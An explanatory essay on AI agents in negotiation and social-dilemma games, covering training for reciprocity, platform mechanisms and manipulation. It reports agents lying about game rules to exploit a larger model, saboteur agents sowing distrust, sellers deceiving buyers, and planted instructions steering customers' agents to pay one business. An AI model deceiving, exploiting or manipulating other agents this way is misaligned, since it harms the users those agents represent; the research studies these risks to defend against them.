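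The friendly agent also created value with its partners, so they may have been right to deal with it. But their satisfaction does not show that they got a fair share. An agent that refuses only partners that seem hostile would have rejected the ruthless negotiator and accepted whatever terms the friendly one offered. To judge whether terms are fair, it needs to know what comparable deals yield.

A single sale rarely provides that knowledge. Anthropic used 782 transactions from four parallel markets, with the same items for sale in each, to find an average difference of less than $3 per item. A company whose agent negotiates with thousands of customers can collect similar records and learn which tactics get better prices. A customer whose agent makes a few purchases a year has too few records to do this, and so may have no reason to refuse the next offer or replace the agent.

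## Can an AI agent be trained to cooperate without being exploited?

An agent with few records of its own could still learn which partners to trust if its developer trained it on thousands of simulated deals. The training method matters, because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make models greedy. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) showed this with several open models in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*. They then trained one of them to cooperate with partners that cooperate and hold back from those that don't.

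### Three games

All three games have two players and last ten rounds. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, but the researchers disguised it by removing its name and calling the moves A and B.

In Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each kind of item is worth either 1 or 10 apiece to a player, and both players know all the values. Each player states how many of each kind it wants. If the two claims for a kind add up to more than ten, the game divides the ten in proportion to the claims. The players' combined payoff is highest when each item goes to whoever values it more, but claiming everything never lowers a player's own payoff in that round.

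Trust-and-Split lets the players talk before they divide ten coins. Each player privately receives a different hand from rock, paper and scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 and the other values it at 1, so neither knows its own value until it learns the other's hand. Each player sends one message, which may be a lie, and then both claim coins. The game then reveals the hands and claims, so a player can punish a lie in the next round.

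If both players are honest and let the winner take every coin, the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, so each averages 50 over many rounds. If both claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 to the winner and 5 to the loser, so each averages 27.5. The table gives the average payoffs per round that follow from each game's rules.

| Game | Both cooperate | Both greedy | Greedy player against a cooperator | Cooperator against a greedy player |
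|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Split No-Comm | 127.5 | 82.5 | 141.7 | 68.3 |
| Trust-and-Split | 50 | 27.5 | 52.5 | 25 |

In Trust-and-Split, a greedy player gains only 2.5 a round by exploiting a cooperator but costs the cooperator 25.

### How ordinary training produces greed

Piche and colleagues first used ordinary reinforcement learning on models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against itself, and training rewarded each player for its own payoff. Every model ended up at the greedy payoff in every game, although all of them had started out more cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Trust-and-Split, the players told each other the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins. Nobody had instructed the models to be ruthless, so a company that trains its agents to earn more for their users could produce the same behaviour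 by accident.

Training the players to maximise their combined payoff solved this problem but left them open to exploitation. The resulting agents averaged 49.9 with each other in Trust-and-Split, but only 17.5 against greedy agents, which averaged 50.6. The cooperators would have earned 27.5 if they had played greedily too.

A much larger model was also vulnerable. The researchers trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to earn as much as possible in Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model about 17 times its size, whose weights stayed fixed. After roughly 50 training steps, the small model began to exploit the large one, and the gap in their payoffs kept widening. Sometimes the small model lied about the rules. For example, when it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and so it should get more of the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B went along with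 this. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, fell for similar lies in a single run.

Both targets ran at low reasoning effort and might have caught the lies if they had reasoned for longer. But the attacker did not need greater general ability, because practising against a target that never changed made it better at this particular contest.

### How Advantage Alignment works

To train an agent that could resist such partners, the researchers adapted a method from *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari et al., 2024). The method is a form of opponent shaping and assumes that a partner will tend to repeat actions that bring it high rewards. An agent can therefore encourage good treatment by making sure the partner benefits from it.

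Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each move by its "advantage", which is how much better the agent did from that round onward than it would have expected to do. Training makes moves with a positive score more likely and moves with a negative score less likely. Advantage Alignment changes the score of a move in round t to

A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × [γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …].

A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage in the current round, and A₂(t) is its partner's. The bracket adds up the agent's advantages in earlier rounds. Because γ is slightly below 1, recent rounds count for more. The constant β sets the weight of the whole added term, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

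The bracket is positive if the agent's recent results have been good and negative if they have been bad. A positive bracket raises the score of moves that help the partner, and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose there has been only one earlier round, and β is 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the settings that Piche and colleagues used for the Prisoner's Dilemma. The agent now makes a move with an advantage of −1 for itself and 3 for its partner. Ordinary training would score this generous move −1 and discourage it, whatever had happened in the earlier round.

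- If the earlier round went well for the agent, with an advantage of 2, the added term is 0.5 × 0.9 × 3 × (0.9 × 2) = 2.43. The total score is 1.43, so training encourages the generous move.
- If the earlier round went badly, with an advantage of −2, the added term is −2.43. The total score is −3.43, so training discourages the move more strongly than usual.

Duque and colleagues used this method to train small neural networks, which learned to play much like tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The method can also teach reciprocity in deals where the rules of a friendly rival strategy such as CAPRI don't apply.

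The weight β needs careful tuning. Agents turn greedy if it is too low, and if it is too high they can raise their scores by doing badly themselves, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Duque and colleagues also proved that the added term has no effect when the players are already at a Nash equilibrium. It therefore can't by itself lead agents out of mutual defection once they have fully settled into it.

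Language models needed two further changes. The agents played about half their games against earlier versions of themselves, and training compared each game with others that had the same random hands or values. Without the earlier versions, agents in Split No-Comm averaged 82.7 when playing each other instead of 111.4. Without the matched comparisons, agents in Trust-and-Split averaged 27.0 instead of 41.3.

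### How the trained agents did

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B eight times on each game and tested the trained agents against several partners. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents cooperated with one another and with partners that always cooperated, and lost only the first round to a partner that always defected. The table shows their average payoffs per round in the other two games.

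| Game | Partner | Trained agent | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split No-Comm | Another trained agent | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Split No-Comm | Unconditional cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |
| Split No-Comm | Greedy agent | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Trust-and-Split | Another trained agent | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Trust-and-Split | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Trust-and-Split | Greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Against greedy partners, the trained agents earned slightly less than the 82.5 and 27.5 they could have earned by being greedy from the start. Finding out whether a partner would cooperate led to this net loss of less than 5%. When two trained agents were paired, both earned 33% more than two greedy agents in Split No-Comm and 51% more in Trust-and-Split.

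These averages include two failed training runs out of eight in each game, which ended in greedy play. If the failed runs in Trust-and-Split averaged 27.5, the other six averaged about 46, close to the maximum of 50. A developer could test for such failures and discard them, since a run took only about 48 hours on one H100 chip. But the method may not transfer easily to other models. When the researchers tried the same settings on Olmo 3 7B, another open model, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

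Simply asking a model to reciprocate was less effective. An untrained Qwen model told to play tit-for-tat did so in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not cooperate reliably in the other two games.

The trained agents also took advantage of partners that never retaliated. In Split No-Comm, they got 134.0 and the cooperator got 102.7, whereas full cooperation would have given each 127.5. The cooperator had no net loss, but its share was unfair by the equal-split standard. Like CAPRI, this training protects the agent that receives it but not the weaker agents it meets.

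The hardest test was an attack like the one that had worked on GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model without this training. The researchers froze the trained 7-billion-parameter agents and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train new agents against them in Trust-and-Split. Over eight runs, the attackers on average failed to get ahead and learned to cooperate, because cooperating earned them the highest reward.

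### Reasoning models and extortionate partners

Some frontier models already reciprocate without this special training. In their October 2026 study, de Melo and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 play 20 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with scripted partners, using nonstandard payoffs of 7, 5, 3 and 2. Half of the partners used a generous zero-determinant strategy and half used an extortionate one. The models cooperated in 91.2% of rounds with the generous partners and 17.7% with the extortionate ones.

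The researchers also told each model beforehand that its partner had a cooperative, competitive or unknown reputation. The models cooperated 61.9% of the time with partners described as cooperative and 41.5% with those described as competitive. Reputation affected cooperation much less than the partner's actual play did.

A false good reputation helped extortioners little, because the models generally played something close to tit-for-tat against them. A bad reputation had a more lasting effect. Claude at first defected against generous partners with a bad reputation but soon switched to cooperating. Two smaller open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, cooperated little with such partners, however generously the partners played.

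The partners also had virtual faces, and some looked regretful after exploiting the model. These expressions had no significant overall effect on how much the reasoning models cooperated, though they had influenced older models. This is mildly reassuring, given how well a friendly manner worked in the large negotiation competition.

The models distinguished more sharply between the two kinds of partner than did the students who played 60 rounds against similar programs, though the payoffs and game length differed. But the models were told that their partners were people, and the study did not test them in long games against partners they knew were computers, where students had given in to extortion. The scripted partners also never adapted, so the results can't show whether refusing would have got a model better terms, or whether an extortioner could have overcome its refusal.

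### Larger groups, unknown payoffs and stronger opponents

The experiments with language models all involved two players, but Duque and colleagues also tested Advantage Alignment on small networks in a seven-player game. The players picked apples that grew back only if enough others remained nearby. Five agents trained with Advantage Alignment played alongside two exploiters and scored 1.63 on a scale where 0 is random play. The next-best method scored 0.94. The result comes from the best of ten training runs, so it is better evidence of what the method can achieve than of how it usually performs.

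*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the general formula for larger groups, which adds up a term for every other player. Each term uses the same record of the agent's own past results, so after a bad round the formula discourages helping any of the other players, including those who did nothing wrong. Friendly rivals face a similar problem in groups.

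Advantage Alignment also requires information about how well the partner is doing, but only during training. A developer that trains two copies of a model in a simulation has this information, and the finished agent sees only what any other player would see. To train an agent for real deals, the developer would have to guess what future partners will want, and a wrong guess could teach the agent to reward the wrong things.

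Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, train an agent without using its partner's actual payoffs. The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each move, and estimates the partner's payoff as what it would receive itself in the partner's position. This requires the two players to have the same moves and broadly similar incentives.

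When this agent always tried to help its partner, an ordinary learner exploited it, getting 3.7 a round to the agent's 0.7 in a Prisoner's Dilemma where the highest payoff was 4. A second version tracked how far the partner's behaviour fell short of cooperation, and defected for a fixed period when the shortfall grew too large. Paired with this version, the ordinary learner learned to cooperate almost fully, and the two together earned 5.99 a round out of a possible 6. These agents were small networks, and nobody has shown that the method works for language models.

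None of these experiments tests a model trained to cooperate safely in a social dilemma against a much stronger one that is trying to exploit it. In the decisive test by Piche and colleagues, attacker and defender were both 7-billion-parameter models. Greater ability would not help an attacker against tit-for-tat in a long Prisoner's Dilemma, but it could help in Trust-and-Split. There the defender has to judge messages as well as moves, and a stronger attacker might invent lies that a weaker one would not.

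Two studies of related skills do use stronger opponents. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models not to reveal secrets that a 35-billion-parameter opponent could exploit, such as their user's budget. Leakage fell from 57.7% to 19.0% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 37.0% to 5.6% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both kept more than 80% of this improvement against Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not used in training. This would help a buyer's agent that tends to reveal its budget. But the opponents did not learn, and the tests measured leakage in single replies, not whether cooperation lasted.

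In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to buy goods as cheaply as possible within a budget. They then tested it against an unfamiliar seller, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. The trained buyer scored 0.408, up from −0.274 before training, on a scale where 1 means capturing the whole joint gain and 0 means no deal. GPT-5.4 scored 0.182 as a buyer against the same seller. The trained model did well against this stronger seller by bargaining harder, but as a result it closed only 75.0% of the deals that could have benefited both sides, compared with 91.4% for GPT-5.4. Each negotiation was independent, so the buyer had no reason to keep the seller willing to deal with it again.

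## Do protective mechanisms hold when agents optimise against them?

A small firm that rents a model usually can't retrain it, so its agent's safety depends largely on the rules of the platforms the agent uses. In theory, repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each sustain cooperation among selfish players. But the theory assumes that players find and follow an equilibrium strategy, and a weak model may do neither. Tewolde and colleagues tested all four mechanisms on language models instructed to maximise only their own points.

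### Six models in four social dilemmas

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, the much older GPT-4o, Alibaba's small Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. None of them is among the strongest models today. They made more than 50,000 decisions in four games:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation paid 2 each and mutual defection 1 each. A lone defector got 3 and its partner 0.
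- In the public goods game, three players each kept a token worth 1 or put it in a pot, which the game multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally.
- In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with the other, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns. Each got 10 if both cooperated and 4 if neither did. If the investor cooperated and its partner kept everything, they got 0 and 20.
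- In the traveler's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers matched, each player got that amount. Otherwise, one got the lower number plus 2 for having named it, and the other got the lower number minus 2. Each player gains by going just below the other, until both name 2.

Under repetition, the models kept the same partner and could see the last three rounds, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Under reputation, they changed partners every round. In one version they saw only their current partner's history, and in another they also saw the histories of that partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, every agent proposed a set of rules and voted on the proposals, and the game used the winning set. A contract took effect only if everyone signed it.

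The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. They also used replicator dynamics to simulate selection, as if users kept moving to the models that earned more. They did not run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Average of all models | GPT-4o | Best model | Population average after selection | GPT-4o after selection |
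|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | −0.13 | 0.14 | 0.02 | −0.34 |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.32 | – | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.40 | – | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.45 | 1.14 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

The mechanisms differed greatly in practice. With contracts, the models achieved 80% of the gain from full cooperation.

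Reputation was the least effective mechanism, and fuller records made it even less effective, although the theorem requires such records to distinguish cheats from agents that punish them. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. When a partner had defected in the previous round, the models defected against it 80% to 100% of the time. A weak agent that punished a cheat would therefore risk being treated as one.

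### The weakest model gained but fell further behind

GPT-4o benefited from every mechanism. Its results in each game show what kind of harm the mechanisms prevented.

| Game | If all defect | If all cooperate | GPT-4o, no mechanism | GPT-4o, repetition | GPT-4o, mediation | GPT-4o, contracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 2 | 0.72 | 1.75 | 1.31 | 1.61 |
| Public goods | 1 | 1.5 | 0.93 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.26 |
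| Traveler's dilemma | 2 | 5 | 1.56 | 2.37 | 2.47 | 2.31 |
| Trust game | 4 | 10 | 4.22 | 9.06 | 6.33 | 7.39 |

Without a mechanism, GPT-4o had a net loss in three of the four games because it often cooperated with models that defected. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it averaged more than the all-defect payoff in every game, so the mechanisms protected it from net losses on average.

Mediation and contracts widened the gap between GPT-4o and the best model. On the rescaled measure, it rose from 0.27 without a mechanism to 0.63 with mediation and 0.69 with contracts. Only repetition and reputation narrowed the gap, and reputation did so partly because no model gained much.

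GPT-4o had trouble with mediation because it often failed to use it. In some cases it correctly wrote in its reasoning that delegating was the best choice, but still picked its action at random to "stay unpredictable". Randomising makes sense in Matching Pennies, but here it meant giving up the mediator's protection. Repetition may have suited GPT-4o better because a bad move affected only one round, whereas failing to delegate spoiled the whole game.

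Contracts can also be too complicated for weak models. A Stag Hunt, in which cooperating is already the best response to a cooperator, served as a check. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B both averaged about 3.5 out of a possible 5 under contracts, roughly what they earned with no mechanism, compared with more than 4.3 under every other mechanism.

General ability did not guarantee safety, and the stronger model sometimes did worse than the weaker one. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85, less than the 1 it would have earned if everyone had defected. Claude's average is very uncertain (±0.62), but Tewolde and colleagues also noticed that Claude could be too nice under contracts to partners that occasionally defected.

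#### What selection hides

After selection, the population average was close to 1 with each of repetition, mediation and contracts, but fell to 0.02 without a mechanism. These results are good evidence that cooperation can survive competition between selfish agents, but much weaker evidence that the mechanisms protect weak agents.

Suppose half the agents in a population earn 1 each and the other half, a weaker type, earn 0.4 each, for an average of 0.7. If selection shrinks the weaker type to 1% of the population and neither type's payoff changes, the average rises to 0.994 because most of the low earners are gone.

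GPT-4o fared similarly under contracts. It would have earned 0.37 against the population that remained after selection, down from 0.45 at the start. In the traveler's dilemma it would have averaged about 1.6, a net loss. It again did better under repetition, where its payoff rose from 0.50 to 0.64 as its partners became more cooperative.

The outlook is better for the people whom agents represent than for the agents, because a user who can switch models doesn't have to accept GPT-4o's results. Switching need not be expensive, since the two versions of Gemini 3 Flash did best under both mediation and contracts, and only Qwen3-30B cost less to run. The users at risk are those who can't switch or don't notice that they should, like the participants in Project Deal who rated their weaker agents' deals as equally fair.

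### Who wrote the rules

A weak model does not have to design a good mechanism if another agent proposes one. Tewolde and colleagues checked whether each proposal made cooperation stable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, everyone delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators. The rate was lower in the other two games, largely because GPT-4o and, depending on the game, Qwen3-30B or GPT-5.2 designed poor mediators.

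The test for contracts was stricter. A proposal passed if it made cooperating at least as good as any other action, whatever the other players did. In the public goods game 94% of proposals passed, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma 81% did. In the trust game, which was harder, 83% of Claude's proposals passed, compared with 50% to 67% for the other models.

The vote made up for many of the bad designs, because usually only one agent had to propose a good contract. In most games, at least one proposal won every agent's approval 70% to 90% of the time, and the agents signed the winning contracts even more often.

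However, that author had little scope to favour itself. Each contract attached a payment to an action, and the same payment applied to every player who took that action. If everyone cooperated, the payments cancelled out, so no agent could propose the kind of contract described earlier, in which the weaker side pays the stronger one 1.5 for mutual cooperation. The experiment shows that models can agree on contracts that support cooperation, but it did not test whether strong models would use contracts to take an unfair share. A platform could copy this restriction, but doing so would rule out some useful deals between unequal partners.

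Large penalties were still possible. One contract in the study's prompts gave each cooperator 18 points and took 3 from each defector. In a two-player game, a lone defector would have to give its partner both amounts, a total of 21 points. A penalty like this deters a careful agent, but an agent that sometimes acts at random will occasionally incur it.

### A marketplace under attack

The models in these games played for their own points, and nobody was trying to break the mechanisms. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) added saboteurs to a simulated market. Eighteen copies of DeepSeek-V3, all instructed to be selfish, each produced one of three goods and gained only from consuming the other two. They bartered with their neighbours over 200 rounds. An agent could accept an offer, reject it, or cheat by taking the goods and delivering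 nothing.

The market began without saboteurs. Four joined after round 50, four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. These first saboteurs were simple programs that always cheated. The researchers ran the market once with communication alone and once with each of seven added mechanisms. The table shows how much utility the average honest agent gained.

| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no saboteurs | Rounds 151–200, 16 saboteurs | All 200 rounds |
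|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Freedom to drop and add partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Automatic regulator with fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a court | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Punishment at one's own expense | 189 | 160 | 685 |

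The mediator did best. If both sides delegated a trade to it, it carried out the exchange, so neither could cheat. Agents used it for 57.8% of trades and paid no fee. The regulator produced smaller total gains than the mediator but spread them much more evenly.

Contracts had worked best in the four dilemmas, but in the market they did worse than communication alone because they took too much effort to use for ordinary trade. The agents had adopted one contract for a whole game in the dilemmas, whereas each contracted deal in the market needed its own proposal, signatures and delivery, and agents could trade without a contract. Under contracts, they made 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 under communication alone. They also broke 21.3% of the contracts that came due, despite a penalty worth twice the value of a traded unit. The saboteurs were not the cause, since honest agents' gains under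 contracts were slightly higher at the end than at the start.

Punishment failed for a different reason. An agent could pay 1 to take 3 from a cheat, but it got nothing back, so each agent preferred to let others do it. Victims could also pay 1 to complain to the court and receive 3 if they succeeded, but they seldom did, apparently because the court fined agents whose complaints it rejected. A remedy that depends on the victim complaining may therefore do little for an agent that is unsure of its case.

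#### Optimised saboteurs

Ng and Shen then tried to defeat the mediator. Their new saboteurs still cheated on every trade, but DeepSeek-V3 now wrote their messages and cast their votes on the mediator's rules. The researchers rewrote the saboteurs' instructions six times, learning from each failure. The sixth version did the most damage, reducing honest agents' gains by 13.3%, from 1,556 to 1,350.

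The saboteurs' best tactic targeted honest agents' trust in each other rather than the mediator. They told honest agents about real trades, which the agents could verify, and added unverifiable accusations about their partners' motives. They also flooded the market with tempting offers. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The mediator kept each delegated trade safe, but it couldn't make agents trade with partners they no longer trusted.

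Honest agents continued to gain in every round, so the market did not collapse. But the evidence that the mediator is robust is weaker than this suggests. The first version of the attack raised honest agents' gains by 14%, about as much as the sixth lowered them. The researchers ran each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also defined robustness by comparison with a market with no mechanism under the same attack, but they ran the optimised attacks only against the mediator.

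The saboteurs and the honest agents used the same model, so the simulation provides little evidence of what a much stronger attacker could do. The saboteurs' only goal was to cause harm. An agent that exploits others for profit would benefit if they kept trading, and might be harder to detect.

#### Deposits that pay the victim

A market can give victims a better reason to challenge deception. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated an online shop in which GPT-4o agents bought and sold products whose quality buyers learned only after paying. When reputation was the only protection, sellers exploited its weaknesses without being told to. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which a buyer could win by proving the claim false.

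Suppose a product advertised as high quality sells for 10 and costs 6 to make properly or 2 to make badly. An honest seller earns 4 and a dishonest one 8. If the seller has put down a deposit of 6 and the buyer successfully challenges the claim, the dishonest seller's earnings fall to 2. If buyers challenge false claims with probability q, lying earns 8 − 6q on average, so honesty pays better when q is above 2/3. If a challenge costs 1, the buyer gains a net 5 by making it, whereas punishing a cheat in the barter market left the punisher worse off.

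The weak buyer still has to be wary of claims made without a deposit, since deposits are voluntary, and it has to make the challenge itself. GPT-4o played both buyer and seller in this simulation, so the result does not show how a weak buyer would do against a much stronger seller.

### Manipulation outside the rules

Most mechanisms protect an agent only after it has chosen a partner, so sellers can avoid these protections by influencing the choice. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) studied this in a simulated market that Microsoft built, where customers' agents searched for restaurants or contractors, talked to the businesses' agents and placed orders.

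Some businesses tried to attract orders with false credentials, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors, or text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Weaker models were much easier to manipulate. Planted instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send all their payments to the manipulative business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most tactics but was somewhat vulnerable to the most forceful planted instructions.

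Every model, including those that resisted manipulation, strongly favoured the first offer it received, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage over slower ones. In some conditions, Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. Customers' gains also fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned.

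A contract or mediator would not correct these mistakes, because it would still carry out a deal with the wrong seller. The market platform could help by checking credentials before displaying them, and by holding offers briefly and presenting them together, as batch auctions do with orders on an exchange. Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025. Newer ones may compare offers better, but businesses' agents will also have become more persuasive.

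### Rules that need only an honest answer

Strategy-proof rules require the least from an agent because it only has to state what it wants. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that language models told the truth more often under these rules than under others, and the rules worked even better for them than for people. Under the Boston school-choice system, which rewards dishonest rankings, the models misreported their preferences whenever doing so benefited them.

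This encouraging result doesn't hold equally for every model. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) reports on an auction in which bidding one's true value is always a best choice. One model bid exactly its true value in all 30 trials. Another did so in only one trial, although its bids were usually close. In every trial, the item still went to the bidder who valued it most, so these errors did little damage. They could matter more when rival bids are close together, because an agent that bids below its true value may then lose an item it would have gained from buying.

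### What weaker agents must do and who must enforce the rules

The mechanisms place different burdens on weaker agents. The table compares these burdens with what someone else has to provide.

| Mechanism | What the weaker agent must do | Who must enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Return cooperation and stop cooperating with cheats | Nobody, if both sides expect to meet again |
| Reputation | Read records and judge why a partner defected | A platform that keeps records and prevents agents from changing names |
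| Mediation | Delegate every time, to a mediator with safe rules | A party that both sides trust to act for them |
| Contracts | Judge the terms, sign, and avoid costly mistakes | Someone who can see what each side did and collect payments |
| Deposits | Notice when a claim has no deposit, and challenge false claims | A platform that holds the money and checks quality |
| Strategy-proof rules | State its true preferences | Whoever runs the auction or matching system |

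A platform can lighten some of these burdens. Making delegation the default would have made GPT-4o's failures to delegate matter less. A platform could also reject unsafe mediators before a vote by checking their rules. A simple check would catch, for example, a mediator that cooperates even when only one side delegates, which leaves that side with a payoff of 0 against a defector.

The standards that agents use to communicate include no such protection. Albayaydh and Zhao note that A2A, a widely used standard that Google introduced for messages between agents, specifies how to deliver an offer but does not ensure that the resulting deal is fair or safe from manipulation. They propose software that checks each message against the rules of the negotiation before passing it on. In their tests, this made outcomes more consistent.

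Whether anyone can impose such checks depends on where the agents interact. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings. If one organisation runs all the agents, it can choose any mechanism and make it compulsory. If several organisations share a platform, they have to agree on the rules and who enforces them, and the strongest member may prefer rules that suit it. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents.

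Repetition is the only mechanism in the table that can work there without an enforcer. GPT-4o also earned the most under repetition, both before and after selection. But repetition gives a weak agent little protection from a partner that has many other customers or can return under a new name.
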